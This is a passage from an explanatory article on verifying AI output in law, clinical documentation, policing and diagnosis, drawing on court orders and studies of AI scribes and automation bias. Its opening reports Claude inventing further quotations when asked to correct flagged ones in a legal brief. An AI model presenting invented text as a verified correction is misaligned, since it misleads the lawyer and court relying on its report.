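The Louisiana lawyer in the first section, who asked Claude to correct the quotations his clerk had flagged, made a similar mistake with a single tool. Claude invented more, according to the May 2026 order in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* adds that the judge found seven quotations that were missing from the earlier rulings or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI.

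When a user asks an AI tool to correct a quotation from a judicial opinion, the tool generates new text. Unless it opens the opinion, its only new information is the hint that the earlier wording was wrong. It can produce another sentence in the style of a judge without being able to check it against the opinion. Models also learn to guess in training, which probably makes them less likely to admit that they can't find the quotation.

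A chatbot from another company may catch errors that the first one missed. But if it also relies only on its training, it may fail to flag the same invented case, because both companies trained their models on much of the same text. An independent check needs evidence that the draft's author didn't have or use. For a case citation, that evidence is the court's opinion.

An AI tool can help a lawyer check a citation much faster by retrieving the opinion from a database and showing the relevant passage beside the draft. If the tool only reports "citation verified", she has to trust another AI output.

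The clerk's check in *Brooks* worked, but the error got through because nobody checked the replacement text. A citation or quotation that has been changed should be checked again from the first step, and the final check should come after all editing is finished. The lawyer now promises a final check of every citation and quotation by "a human with a law degree".

Deleting a bad citation may not be enough. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which a filing dropped invented cases but kept the statements of law they were cited for. The court called this a coverup. If a citation fails a check, the claim it supported needs another source or has to be removed.

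### Can the other side be relied on to notice?

*Dec v. Mullin*, which a federal appeals court decided in March 2026, is a reason to doubt that opposing lawyers provide a reliable second check on a brief, even though they have a strong incentive to find its mistakes. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) says that one side's brief cited two nonexistent cases and contained a false quotation. The lawyer denied using AI at the hearing and later admitted copying the passage from another brief, which nobody could then locate.

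Opposing counsel had missed the errors too. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) reports that the court said this gave it pause, "albeit to a lesser degree", but did not sanction opposing counsel. The court admonished the lawyer who had filed the brief and imposed no further penalty, partly because the errors were unintentional and the lawyer was contrite.

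The false citations supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. The opponent would have gained little by looking them up, which is probably why they survived. Opponents are more likely to check the cases that could decide the outcome. Errors in routine passages may last longer, and a later lawyer can copy them into another brief, as seems to have happened here.

Opponents have caught errors in other cases. National Law Review describes an April 2026 bankruptcy case in which opposing lawyers noticed invented cases in an emergency motion and told the party that had filed it, which then reported itself to the court. Opponents can also find subtler errors. Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) describes an opponent that reported real cases cited for points they did not support, along with false quotations. MacMull, who caught the errors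 in *Flycatcher*, was technically on the same side as Feldman.

But opposing counsel may be using the same tools just as carelessly. In June 2026, a Mississippi judge sanctioned four lawyers across both sides of a contract case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026). In *Brooks*, the judge found the quotations. Lowe's alleged a wider habit of misquotation at the other firm only after the judge had opened an inquiry, according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026).

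Nobody knows how often opponents miss these errors, because errors that everybody misses leave no record. The fee award in *Flycatcher* may encourage more opponents to look for them. But opponents see a brief only after it is filed, so their checks come too late to help the lawyer who filed it.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Vaquill reports that Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The total was 1,455 in May. The database lists court and tribunal decisions, mostly ones in which a judge found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. One entry can cover many false citations.

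Vaquill counts 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving a lawyer. Charlotin flags 116 of those 587 as leading to a professional sanction. The figure of 2,184 is therefore not the number of lawyers courts have sanctioned.

The count also can't give an error rate, because that would require knowing how many court filings used AI and how many of those contained errors, including the errors that nobody caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the database misses cases: many errors escape notice, judges don't mention every error they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases that Charlotin and others search.

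Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If lawyers filed four times as many AI-assisted briefs and courts recorded twice as many bad ones, the recorded rate would halve even though the count doubled. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. Yet Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research that found the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. These reports can both be true if cases peaked early in the year. The number may have fallen because lawyers started to check more carefully or because judges stopped writing about a familiar problem.

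### How often legal research tools are wrong

Error rates have to come from tests in which someone checks every answer. UNC Law Library cites *Hallucination Free?*, an article by Magesh and colleagues (2025), for hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. The article first appeared in 2024, and the products have changed since. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a real source that did not support it, so a rate of 33% doesn't mean that a third of the cited cases did not exist.

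The newer test by Das and colleagues, described in the first section, doesn't give a rate for invented cases either. A lawyer would want that rate kept separate from the rate for real cases that don't support the claim, because it takes a minute to discover that a case doesn't exist and perhaps an hour to discover that a long opinion doesn't support what it's cited for.

Court records show how common each type of error is, but only among errors that someone caught. LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors in a commercial analysis, which Legal Reader summarizes, and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, since they are harder to catch than invented ones. Outdated law appears even less often in these records. Blaze News found only about 45 examples in Charlotin's database,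 compared with about 1,500 of invented case law, though differences in detection may explain part of that gap too.

Charlotin's data can't establish whether specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, although the article on courts cracking down says the data suggests they are. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of those involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers. Nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how many lawyers use each tool.

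Vendors' claims about their own tools have not been reliable. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarizes a review by Charlotin, who thought most of the main vendors had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 appeal that Vaquill describes, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

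A tool connected to a real case database should invent fewer cases than a chatbot without one. It can still cite a real case for a proposition the case doesn't support, and the working link may make the error look more credible. A lawyer using such a tool should expect a larger share of the errors to be ones she can find only by reading the case.

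## Checking notes and summaries of what happened

To check a draft clinical note or discharge summary, a doctor has to compare it with a recording, the patient's chart or her own memory, all of which have gaps. A clinical note describes a conversation that happened once, usually with only the doctor and the patient in the room, and a discharge summary condenses several days of care by several people. A legal citation is easier to check because it refers to a text that anyone can open.

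Much of the recent evidence is about AI scribes, which record the consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note. The doctor then edits and signs the note. Tools for discharge summaries usually work from notes already in the chart, so an error in those notes can end up in the summary.

### What the recording, the chart and memory leave out

A recording is the best evidence of what people said, but it misses what nobody said aloud, such as a patient's limp. Digital scribes also write notes from a transcript, which can differ from the recording. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played five scribes recordings of 14 simulated visits. The four that produced full transcripts made an average of about 14 errors per visit that could have affected the note, and about a fifth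 of those errors reached it. A doctor would not catch those errors by comparing the note with the transcript, because the transcript contains them too.

The chart is better for laboratory results and prescriptions, but it contains only what staff entered, so it lacked the two falls in the first section's discharge letter. Doctors can fill such gaps from memory, but memory fades, and a doctor who has seen twenty people in a day can confuse two of them.

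Even a clinician's note is not a fully reliable reference for checking other notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Their standard was strict, since a good short note leaves out much of a conversation. Still, a checker who trusts an earlier note completely will copy some of its mistakes.

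### Why omissions are hard to see

Anderson and colleagues point out that correcting an omission means both recognising that something is missing and recalling what it was. A doctor reading a note may notice the wrong dose of a drug, but if the note leaves the drug out, she has to remember that the patient takes it.

A clinical note should leave out some of what was said. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, observes that turning a transcript into a record takes judgement about what can safely be left out. The checker is looking for missing facts that would change what the next clinician does.

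AI models are poor at finding omissions too. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and asked a model to judge each note against the transcript. Across eight versions of the task, the model ranked the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact. When a fact was missing, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

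The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6% of the complete notes. A list probably helps doctors too, because "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" is easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" But the experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show how much a list would help a doctor.

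Doctors may not share the models' particular weakness in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the other errors, so reading a draft through seems to be a weak check for both.

### How to check a clinical note or discharge summary

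The order matters because a doctor who reads a fluent draft first will probably check the details in it and forget anything it left out.

1. Before opening the draft, list the critical items: diagnoses, drugs and doses, allergies, important results (including any still awaited) and follow-up. For a hospital stay, include drugs that someone stopped or changed.
2. Look for each item in the draft and compare it with the chart or recording.
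3. Go back through the chart or recording for anything important that the list also lacks. Then add what only you, the patient or the family know.
4. Read the whole draft and trace any statement you don't recognise to a source. If you can't find one, delete the statement.
5. Correct the draft, reread the changed passages and sign.

For the 81-year-old woman with pneumonia, the doctor's list might read "pneumonia, blood-pressure tablet stopped day three, kidney function abnormal, two falls". Comparing it with the draft reveals the wrong kidney result and the stopped tablet that the draft still includes. It also reveals the missing falls, provided the doctor wrote the list before forgetting them. The second chest X-ray isn't on the list, so the doctor finds that error only by reading the whole letter and checking the chart.

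For a routine clinic visit, the list can be a few words under printed headings. Drugs and allergies deserve the most care. In a companion paper, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found that allergy and medication errors were the largest group. One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another replaced Cetraben, an emollient, with the antihistamine cetirizine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

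The checker should also confirm that each recorded event happened. Two of the three scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. One note recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception, and another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. These errors are easy to miss because the drug or test is the right one.

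*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms the patient reported. A list limited to drugs and diagnoses will miss these, but a heading such as "home, worries, what was normal" would cover many of them.

A correction can also miss other places where the same error appears. Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in their test notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. A doctor who corrects a dose in the medication list should search for the drug's name in case the old dose is still in the plan.

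### How often scribes make mistakes

Most audits use recorded or simulated visits, but in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated drafts from their own clinics (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The table compares this pilot with the two audits already mentioned.

| Audit | Material | Who judged | Errors | Omissions | Severity |
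|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated visits, five scribes, 2024–25 | Graders with a list of key facts for each visit | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong | 76.3% of errors | 3.0 errors per note with potential for moderate to severe harm |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real visits, one scribe, 2024 | The physicians who saw the patients | About a third of notes | 18% of notes | 5.3% of notes had an error that risked serious harm |
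| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from recorded and scripted consultations, three scribes, 2026 | AI models, with samples checked by two clinicians | 31.3% of notes | 15.4% of notes | 77% of graded errors could plausibly change care or safety |

It is partly a coincidence that the figures in the last two rows are both about a third. Physicians in the Davis pilot could report only the errors they noticed, often from memory. Fox and colleagues counted only the errors that remained after a review by AI reviewers, which had to reject a suspected error if they could defend the note at all. The two clinicians who checked samples agreed with nearly every error the reviewers kept, but they also thought all 13 of the rejected ones they saw were real errors.

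Changing that standard greatly changed the result. Fox and colleagues found errors in between 28% and 97% of notes in a re-reviewed sample, depending on the instructions and models they used. A hospital comparing two products should therefore test both in the same way, because the vendors' own error rates may reflect different standards. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that evaluates AI output, so they have a commercial interest in the question, though they have published their prompts and findings.

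The test conditions inflated the error rate. The scribes had no access to the patient record, so they often invented a patient's name or sex. Without these errors and the invented dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Anderson and colleagues found a much larger role for omissions, probably because they graded every note against a fixed list of facts. The worst tool, which was free, got 46% of the key facts wrong or left them out, compared with 17% to 23% for the four commercial tools. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions. The only error they judged potentially fatal was in a case of pneumonia with sepsis. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic, but the free tool recorded that admission would be considered and antibiotics given only if tests confirmed an infection.

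According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), clinical and technical staff in Ontario tested AI scribes from 20 vendors. More than half of the vendors' products gave incorrect medical information, 45% fabricated something and 30% left something out. These are shares of vendors with at least one such error, so they don't measure how many notes were wrong. JMIR reports that physicians objected because the tests didn't include the doctor's review of each note. The objection is fair if the question is what ends up in the chart, but the doctor still has to catch these errors.

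### AI and physician discharge summaries

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) is the blinded comparison of 100 summaries mentioned in the first section. It used stays of three to six days at a San Francisco hospital. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, wrote the narrative part of each summary from the chart notes. Twenty-two physicians reviewed the model's version and the original physician's version without knowing which was which.

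The reviewers rated overall quality about the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI summaries and 3.77 for the physicians'. But the AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the physicians'. Omissions made up most of the difference, averaging 1.75 per AI summary and 0.86 per physician summary. The reviewers found the AI summaries more concise and coherent, which may be why the overall ratings were similar. A reviewer who judges only a summary's overall quality could easily miss omissions.

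Physicians' summaries contained about as many apparent fabrications as the AI's (0.31 and 0.23 per summary). Some of the physicians' may have been true, because the reviewers compared everything with the notes, and a detail that a physician remembered but nobody had written down would have looked invented.

The average error was about as harmful in the AI summaries as in the physician summaries. Each AI summary as a whole scored higher for potential harm (an average of 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7), probably because it had more errors, but both scores are low. Of the six AI errors that reviewers thought could cause permanent harm or worse, five were omissions. The test compared unedited AI drafts with finished physician summaries, so it shows what a doctor would have to fix.

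A larger Dutch study found a similar pattern with a tool built into the hospital's record system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025. The AI summaries were less complete than the physicians' but about as correct. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%.

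### When to check, and what to keep

Doctors will remember a visit best if they check the draft right afterward, but some will have another patient waiting, and a test result may arrive later. A reasonable compromise is to write the list straight after the visit and check the draft against it the same day. In the Davis pilot, the median gap between a visit and the physician's rating of the note was 3.9 hours, and for a quarter of the notes it was about 21 hours or more. Doctors who wait that long without a list may not remember what the draft left out.

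AI can start drafting a hospital discharge summary before the patient's last day. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* describes a unit where 11 physicians received updated drafts for their patients every morning. A doctor could then correct the draft's record of a drug change on the day it happened, although daily drafts also give doctors more to read.

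Deleting the recording protects the patient's privacy, and many patients would prefer it. But if the hospital deletes it before the doctor signs the note, she can't replay it to check who said what. It makes sense to keep the recording at least until she signs, and longer if someone disputes the note or the hospital plans to audit a sample of notes.

Keeping the first draft lets a reviewer compare it with the signed note and see what the doctor changed. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a Melbourne hospital collected the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the final note for each visit. With all three, the reviewer can tell which errors the doctor fixed and which she missed.

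Some tools link each sentence of a note to the passage of the transcript it came from. This makes invented details much easier to find, since a made-up examination should have no passage to link to. The links don't help the doctor find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. Links should also open the audio, because a doctor who checks only the transcript may confirm an error that began there.

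### How much time is left after editing?

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Adoption cut documentation time by 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. If visits last 20 minutes, that is about 40 seconds per patient. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* estimates a saving of 73 seconds per visit, or 28%.

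These savings should include the editing doctors did in the record system, but not any checking they skipped. An extra minute of checking per note would erase a saving of 40 seconds and most of a saving of 73 seconds. Doctors may still want a scribe for other reasons. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* summarizes a randomized trial in which two scribes each improved doctors' well-being.

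The time saved also depends on what an AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which physicians wrote more of the note themselves and spent longer on it with an AI scribe than with a human one.

Editing data can't show whether doctors are checking. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 15% of 960 notes unedited, but many of those may have needed no change, since physicians had no concerns about two-thirds of the notes they rated.

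### Social work notes and police reports

Social workers and police officers use similar tools, but the people they write about often have less chance than patients to correct errors. A patient may see the note online or notice a wrong prescription, while a mother under investigation by child protection services may not learn what is in the record until a court hearing, if at all.

Small changes matter a great deal in these documents. For example, a mother might say that she used to leave her son with her brother, and the draft might say that she still does. The medical audits suggest that such errors are likely. Fox and colleagues found notes that attributed a relative's cancer to the wrong family member, and others that said a patient denied having a problem the patient had reported.

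A social worker's list should therefore separate what she saw from what each person told her, and allegations from facts. It should also include anything in the family's favour, because a draft that leaves this out can be unfair even if every sentence is accurate. Where it is safe, she can read the key passages back to the person they describe.

For police reports, the record to check against is usually body-camera footage. Draft One, a tool from the camera manufacturer Axon, drafts reports from the footage's audio, so it can't detect what the officer saw or smelled. Officers should write down their own account of the main events before they read the draft. A fluent draft could alter what they remember, and they may have to testify about those events later.

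AI drafts may save little time to offset the time these checks take. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial at a New Hampshire police department, Adams and colleagues found that officers did not write reports any faster with AI drafts.

Draft One originally did not keep its first draft of a report, so a defence lawyer who found a damaging phrase could not have told whether it came from the officer or the software. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of the footage the tool used. The lawyer can then see what the officer changed, but she has to watch the footage to find what both the tool and the officer left out.

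## Checking advice on a judgement

A checker can't look up everything an AI tool writes. The hospital record of the 81-year-old woman with pneumonia shows that the ward stopped her blood-pressure tablet on day three, and a doctor can confirm that in a minute. The record doesn't show whether she should restart it at home. That depends on how likely she is to fall, how much the tablet would lower her risk of a stroke, and whether she worries more about a fall or a stroke. Two good doctors could disagree, and they might never learn who was right, because a patient who has a stroke without the tablet might have had one anyway.

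Lawyers face the same difficulty. The tenant's lawyer can read the deposit statute and the *Osei* decision, but she cannot look up whether a judge will believe the landlord or whether her client should settle for $1,500.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, contrasts this with checking an image. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a mammogram, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this could explain a puzzling result from a trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, against 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may not have been able to tell when to take GPT-4's advice, though the trial didn't test that explanation.

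A checker therefore needs to form her own view from the case. If she reads the AI's answer first, it may shape that view, and her agreement is then weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Should the doctor or the AI answer first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then saw the AI's diagnoses and could revise their answers.

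The AI-first group averaged 85% and the answer-first group 82%. That gap could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. It also took about a minute less per case, though this could be chance too.

The averages can't show whether the apparent advantage of reading the AI's answer first comes from good judgement or deference, because GPT-4 alone averaged 87% and people who copied it would score well. The trial also had no planted errors, so it doesn't show which order protects better against a bad answer. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of hormone disorders, provides a little evidence on that. Physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis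 when the AI was wrong, but they were more susceptible to its mistakes when they saw its output early and with little help in interpreting it.

Answering before consulting the AI takes time and carries two other risks. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it against better advice, and the AI can repeat her mistake if it sees her answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the tool along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. Even so, in 48% of a sample of these cases, the model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when it had not seen a physician's answer. The simple remedy is to write the answer down somewhere else and give the AI only the case.

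When a decision could seriously harm someone, an independent answer seems worth a minute of the professional's time. Reading the AI's answer first makes more sense when a doctor wants ideas, such as rare diseases that might explain an odd set of symptoms, and will then test each one herself. Answering first also leaves a record of what she thought before the AI influenced her. In the same trial, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. Such changes could not be counted in the AI-first group because those physicians had not recorded an earlier answer.

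### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the answer-first order to study what happens when the AI shows its sources. They tested CORA, an experimental system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the guideline and textbook passages it based each answer on. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

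For each question, the physician chose an answer and then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages. She judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed her own answer. The invitation to the study didn't mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

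Chanda and colleagues also used two measures that count only the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at the start, but not both:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often physicians adopted correct advice when their own first answer was wrong. They did so in 110 of 171 decisions, or 64.3%.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. They did so in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6%.

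Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who copied every answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so these physicians were not copying blindly. But they made the wrong choice about a third of the time in each situation.

These fractions also imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions. A physician who copied it every time would have beaten the group's 82.6%. A hospital that judges its oversight only by average accuracy could therefore reward physicians for copying CORA without checking it.

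The study's central finding is about the citations. The table splits both measures by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| What the physician did | Saw support in a citation | Saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

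Physicians nearly always kept their own answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong one.

Trusting an answer that seems well supported is reasonable. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. This trust is misplaced when a cited passage covers the right disease or drug but lacks the fact that decides between the possible answers. Suppose an AI tool advises the woman with pneumonia to restart her tablet and cites a guideline that says treating high blood pressure in people over 80 prevents strokes. The guideline may be correct, but her blood pressure was low all week and she has fallen twice.

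The result is an association. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those whom the answer had already persuaded may have rated the passages' support more generously. The researchers would have had to vary the citations to rule this out. The key comparison also rests on 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from about 17% to 53%.

The 11.8-point gain in accuracy is uncertain for a different reason. Every physician answered alone and then again with CORA, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question twice. The baseline in the trial by Everett and colleagues has the same weakness, because it consists of the answer-first group's initial answers.

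The questions were also exam-style, with a fixed list of options that physicians don't get with real patients. The study used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient. The system ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model that the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. A newer model would probably be wrong less often, but the study doesn't show whether physicians would find its remaining errors easier to resist.

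### Planting wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by adding deliberate errors to the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult versions with the errors added in three cases.

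Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other physicians, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The score seems to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so the drop on the three with flawed advice was probably larger. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so.

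The comparison group received good AI advice, so the 14 points measure the gap between good and bad advice, not how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that training is useless. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the harm.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with a similar design, tested a warning. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Three other AI models produced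 the ratings, so a physician who follows the colours is still relying on AI, and a mistake that all three models share could be rated green.

Explanations are a less promising defence. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

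An AI tool can also mislead by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors, but the danger is plausible. A doctor who gives her own answer first has at least looked for the problem before she learns that the AI found nothing.

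In another experiment in the review, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. A colleague asked for a second opinion should therefore also look at the case before seeing anyone else's answer.

### How much does experience help?

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case was a written report of the findings with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and each resident saw either a sound estimate or a deliberately wrong one. The resident then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

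The ten early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, scored 90.7% and 89.3%, so the wrong estimates barely affected them. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents.

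Nobody measured how the early-stage residents would have done without any AI estimate. Wrong estimates may have lowered their score to 45%, or they might have scored little more than that alone and done better only when the estimate was sound. In the first case, the hospital could hide the estimate until the resident has answered. In the second, it could decide that she shouldn't make these decisions without supervision yet. The figures for cancers also rest on only 25 decisions in each condition.

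Wrong advice hardly affected the advanced residents, but it misled even very experienced radiologists in an older experiment. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to Sánchez, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. The radiologists read actual images and first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the system. The residents read written findings, and the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. An experienced doctor can reject advice that plainly contradicts the findings, but she may do much worse when the findings are ambiguous and the system's earlier advice has been correct.

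Seniority can also make doctors overconfident. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct AI alert because it conflicts with a view they already hold. A hospital that relies on a senior doctor to check AI advice should count the good advice the doctor rejects as well as the bad advice the doctor accepts.

### Approving an assessment that the AI has drafted

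Some developers want the AI to do most of the work before a doctor sees the case. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. After the interview, it drafts a message to the patient and a note with a diagnosis and a plan. A physician reads the draft beside the full transcript, edits it, and then either approves the message or asks to speak to the patient.

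Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians didn't know who had conducted each interview. An automated grader marked the leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of the AI's scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing an AI case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

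These results favour the AI as an interviewer, though the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way and Google was testing its own product. The evidence for the approval step is much weaker. The overseeing physicians thought 40% of the sections needed edits likely to matter clinically. Yet their edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Independent physicians rated the final decision favourably in only half of the AI's cases. When they didn't, the most common reason was that they thought the overseer hadn't edited the notes appropriately.

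The overseers may still have been careful. When a draft is already good, most changes to the diagnosis are more likely to spoil it than improve it. But a person whose edits harm the diagnosis more often than they improve it isn't much of a safeguard, even if she reads every word and signs in good faith.

The AI's questions also limited what the overseer could know. Each scenario had ten warning symptoms the interviewer was supposed to cover, and the AI covered about 64% of them, more than either group of clinicians. An overseer reading the transcript can't tell how the patient would have answered a question nobody asked, so she has to notice the gap and contact the patient. She would probably do better to read the transcript first and write down her own diagnosis and any missing questions before opening the AI's assessment, though this would use up some of the time the system is meant to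 save.

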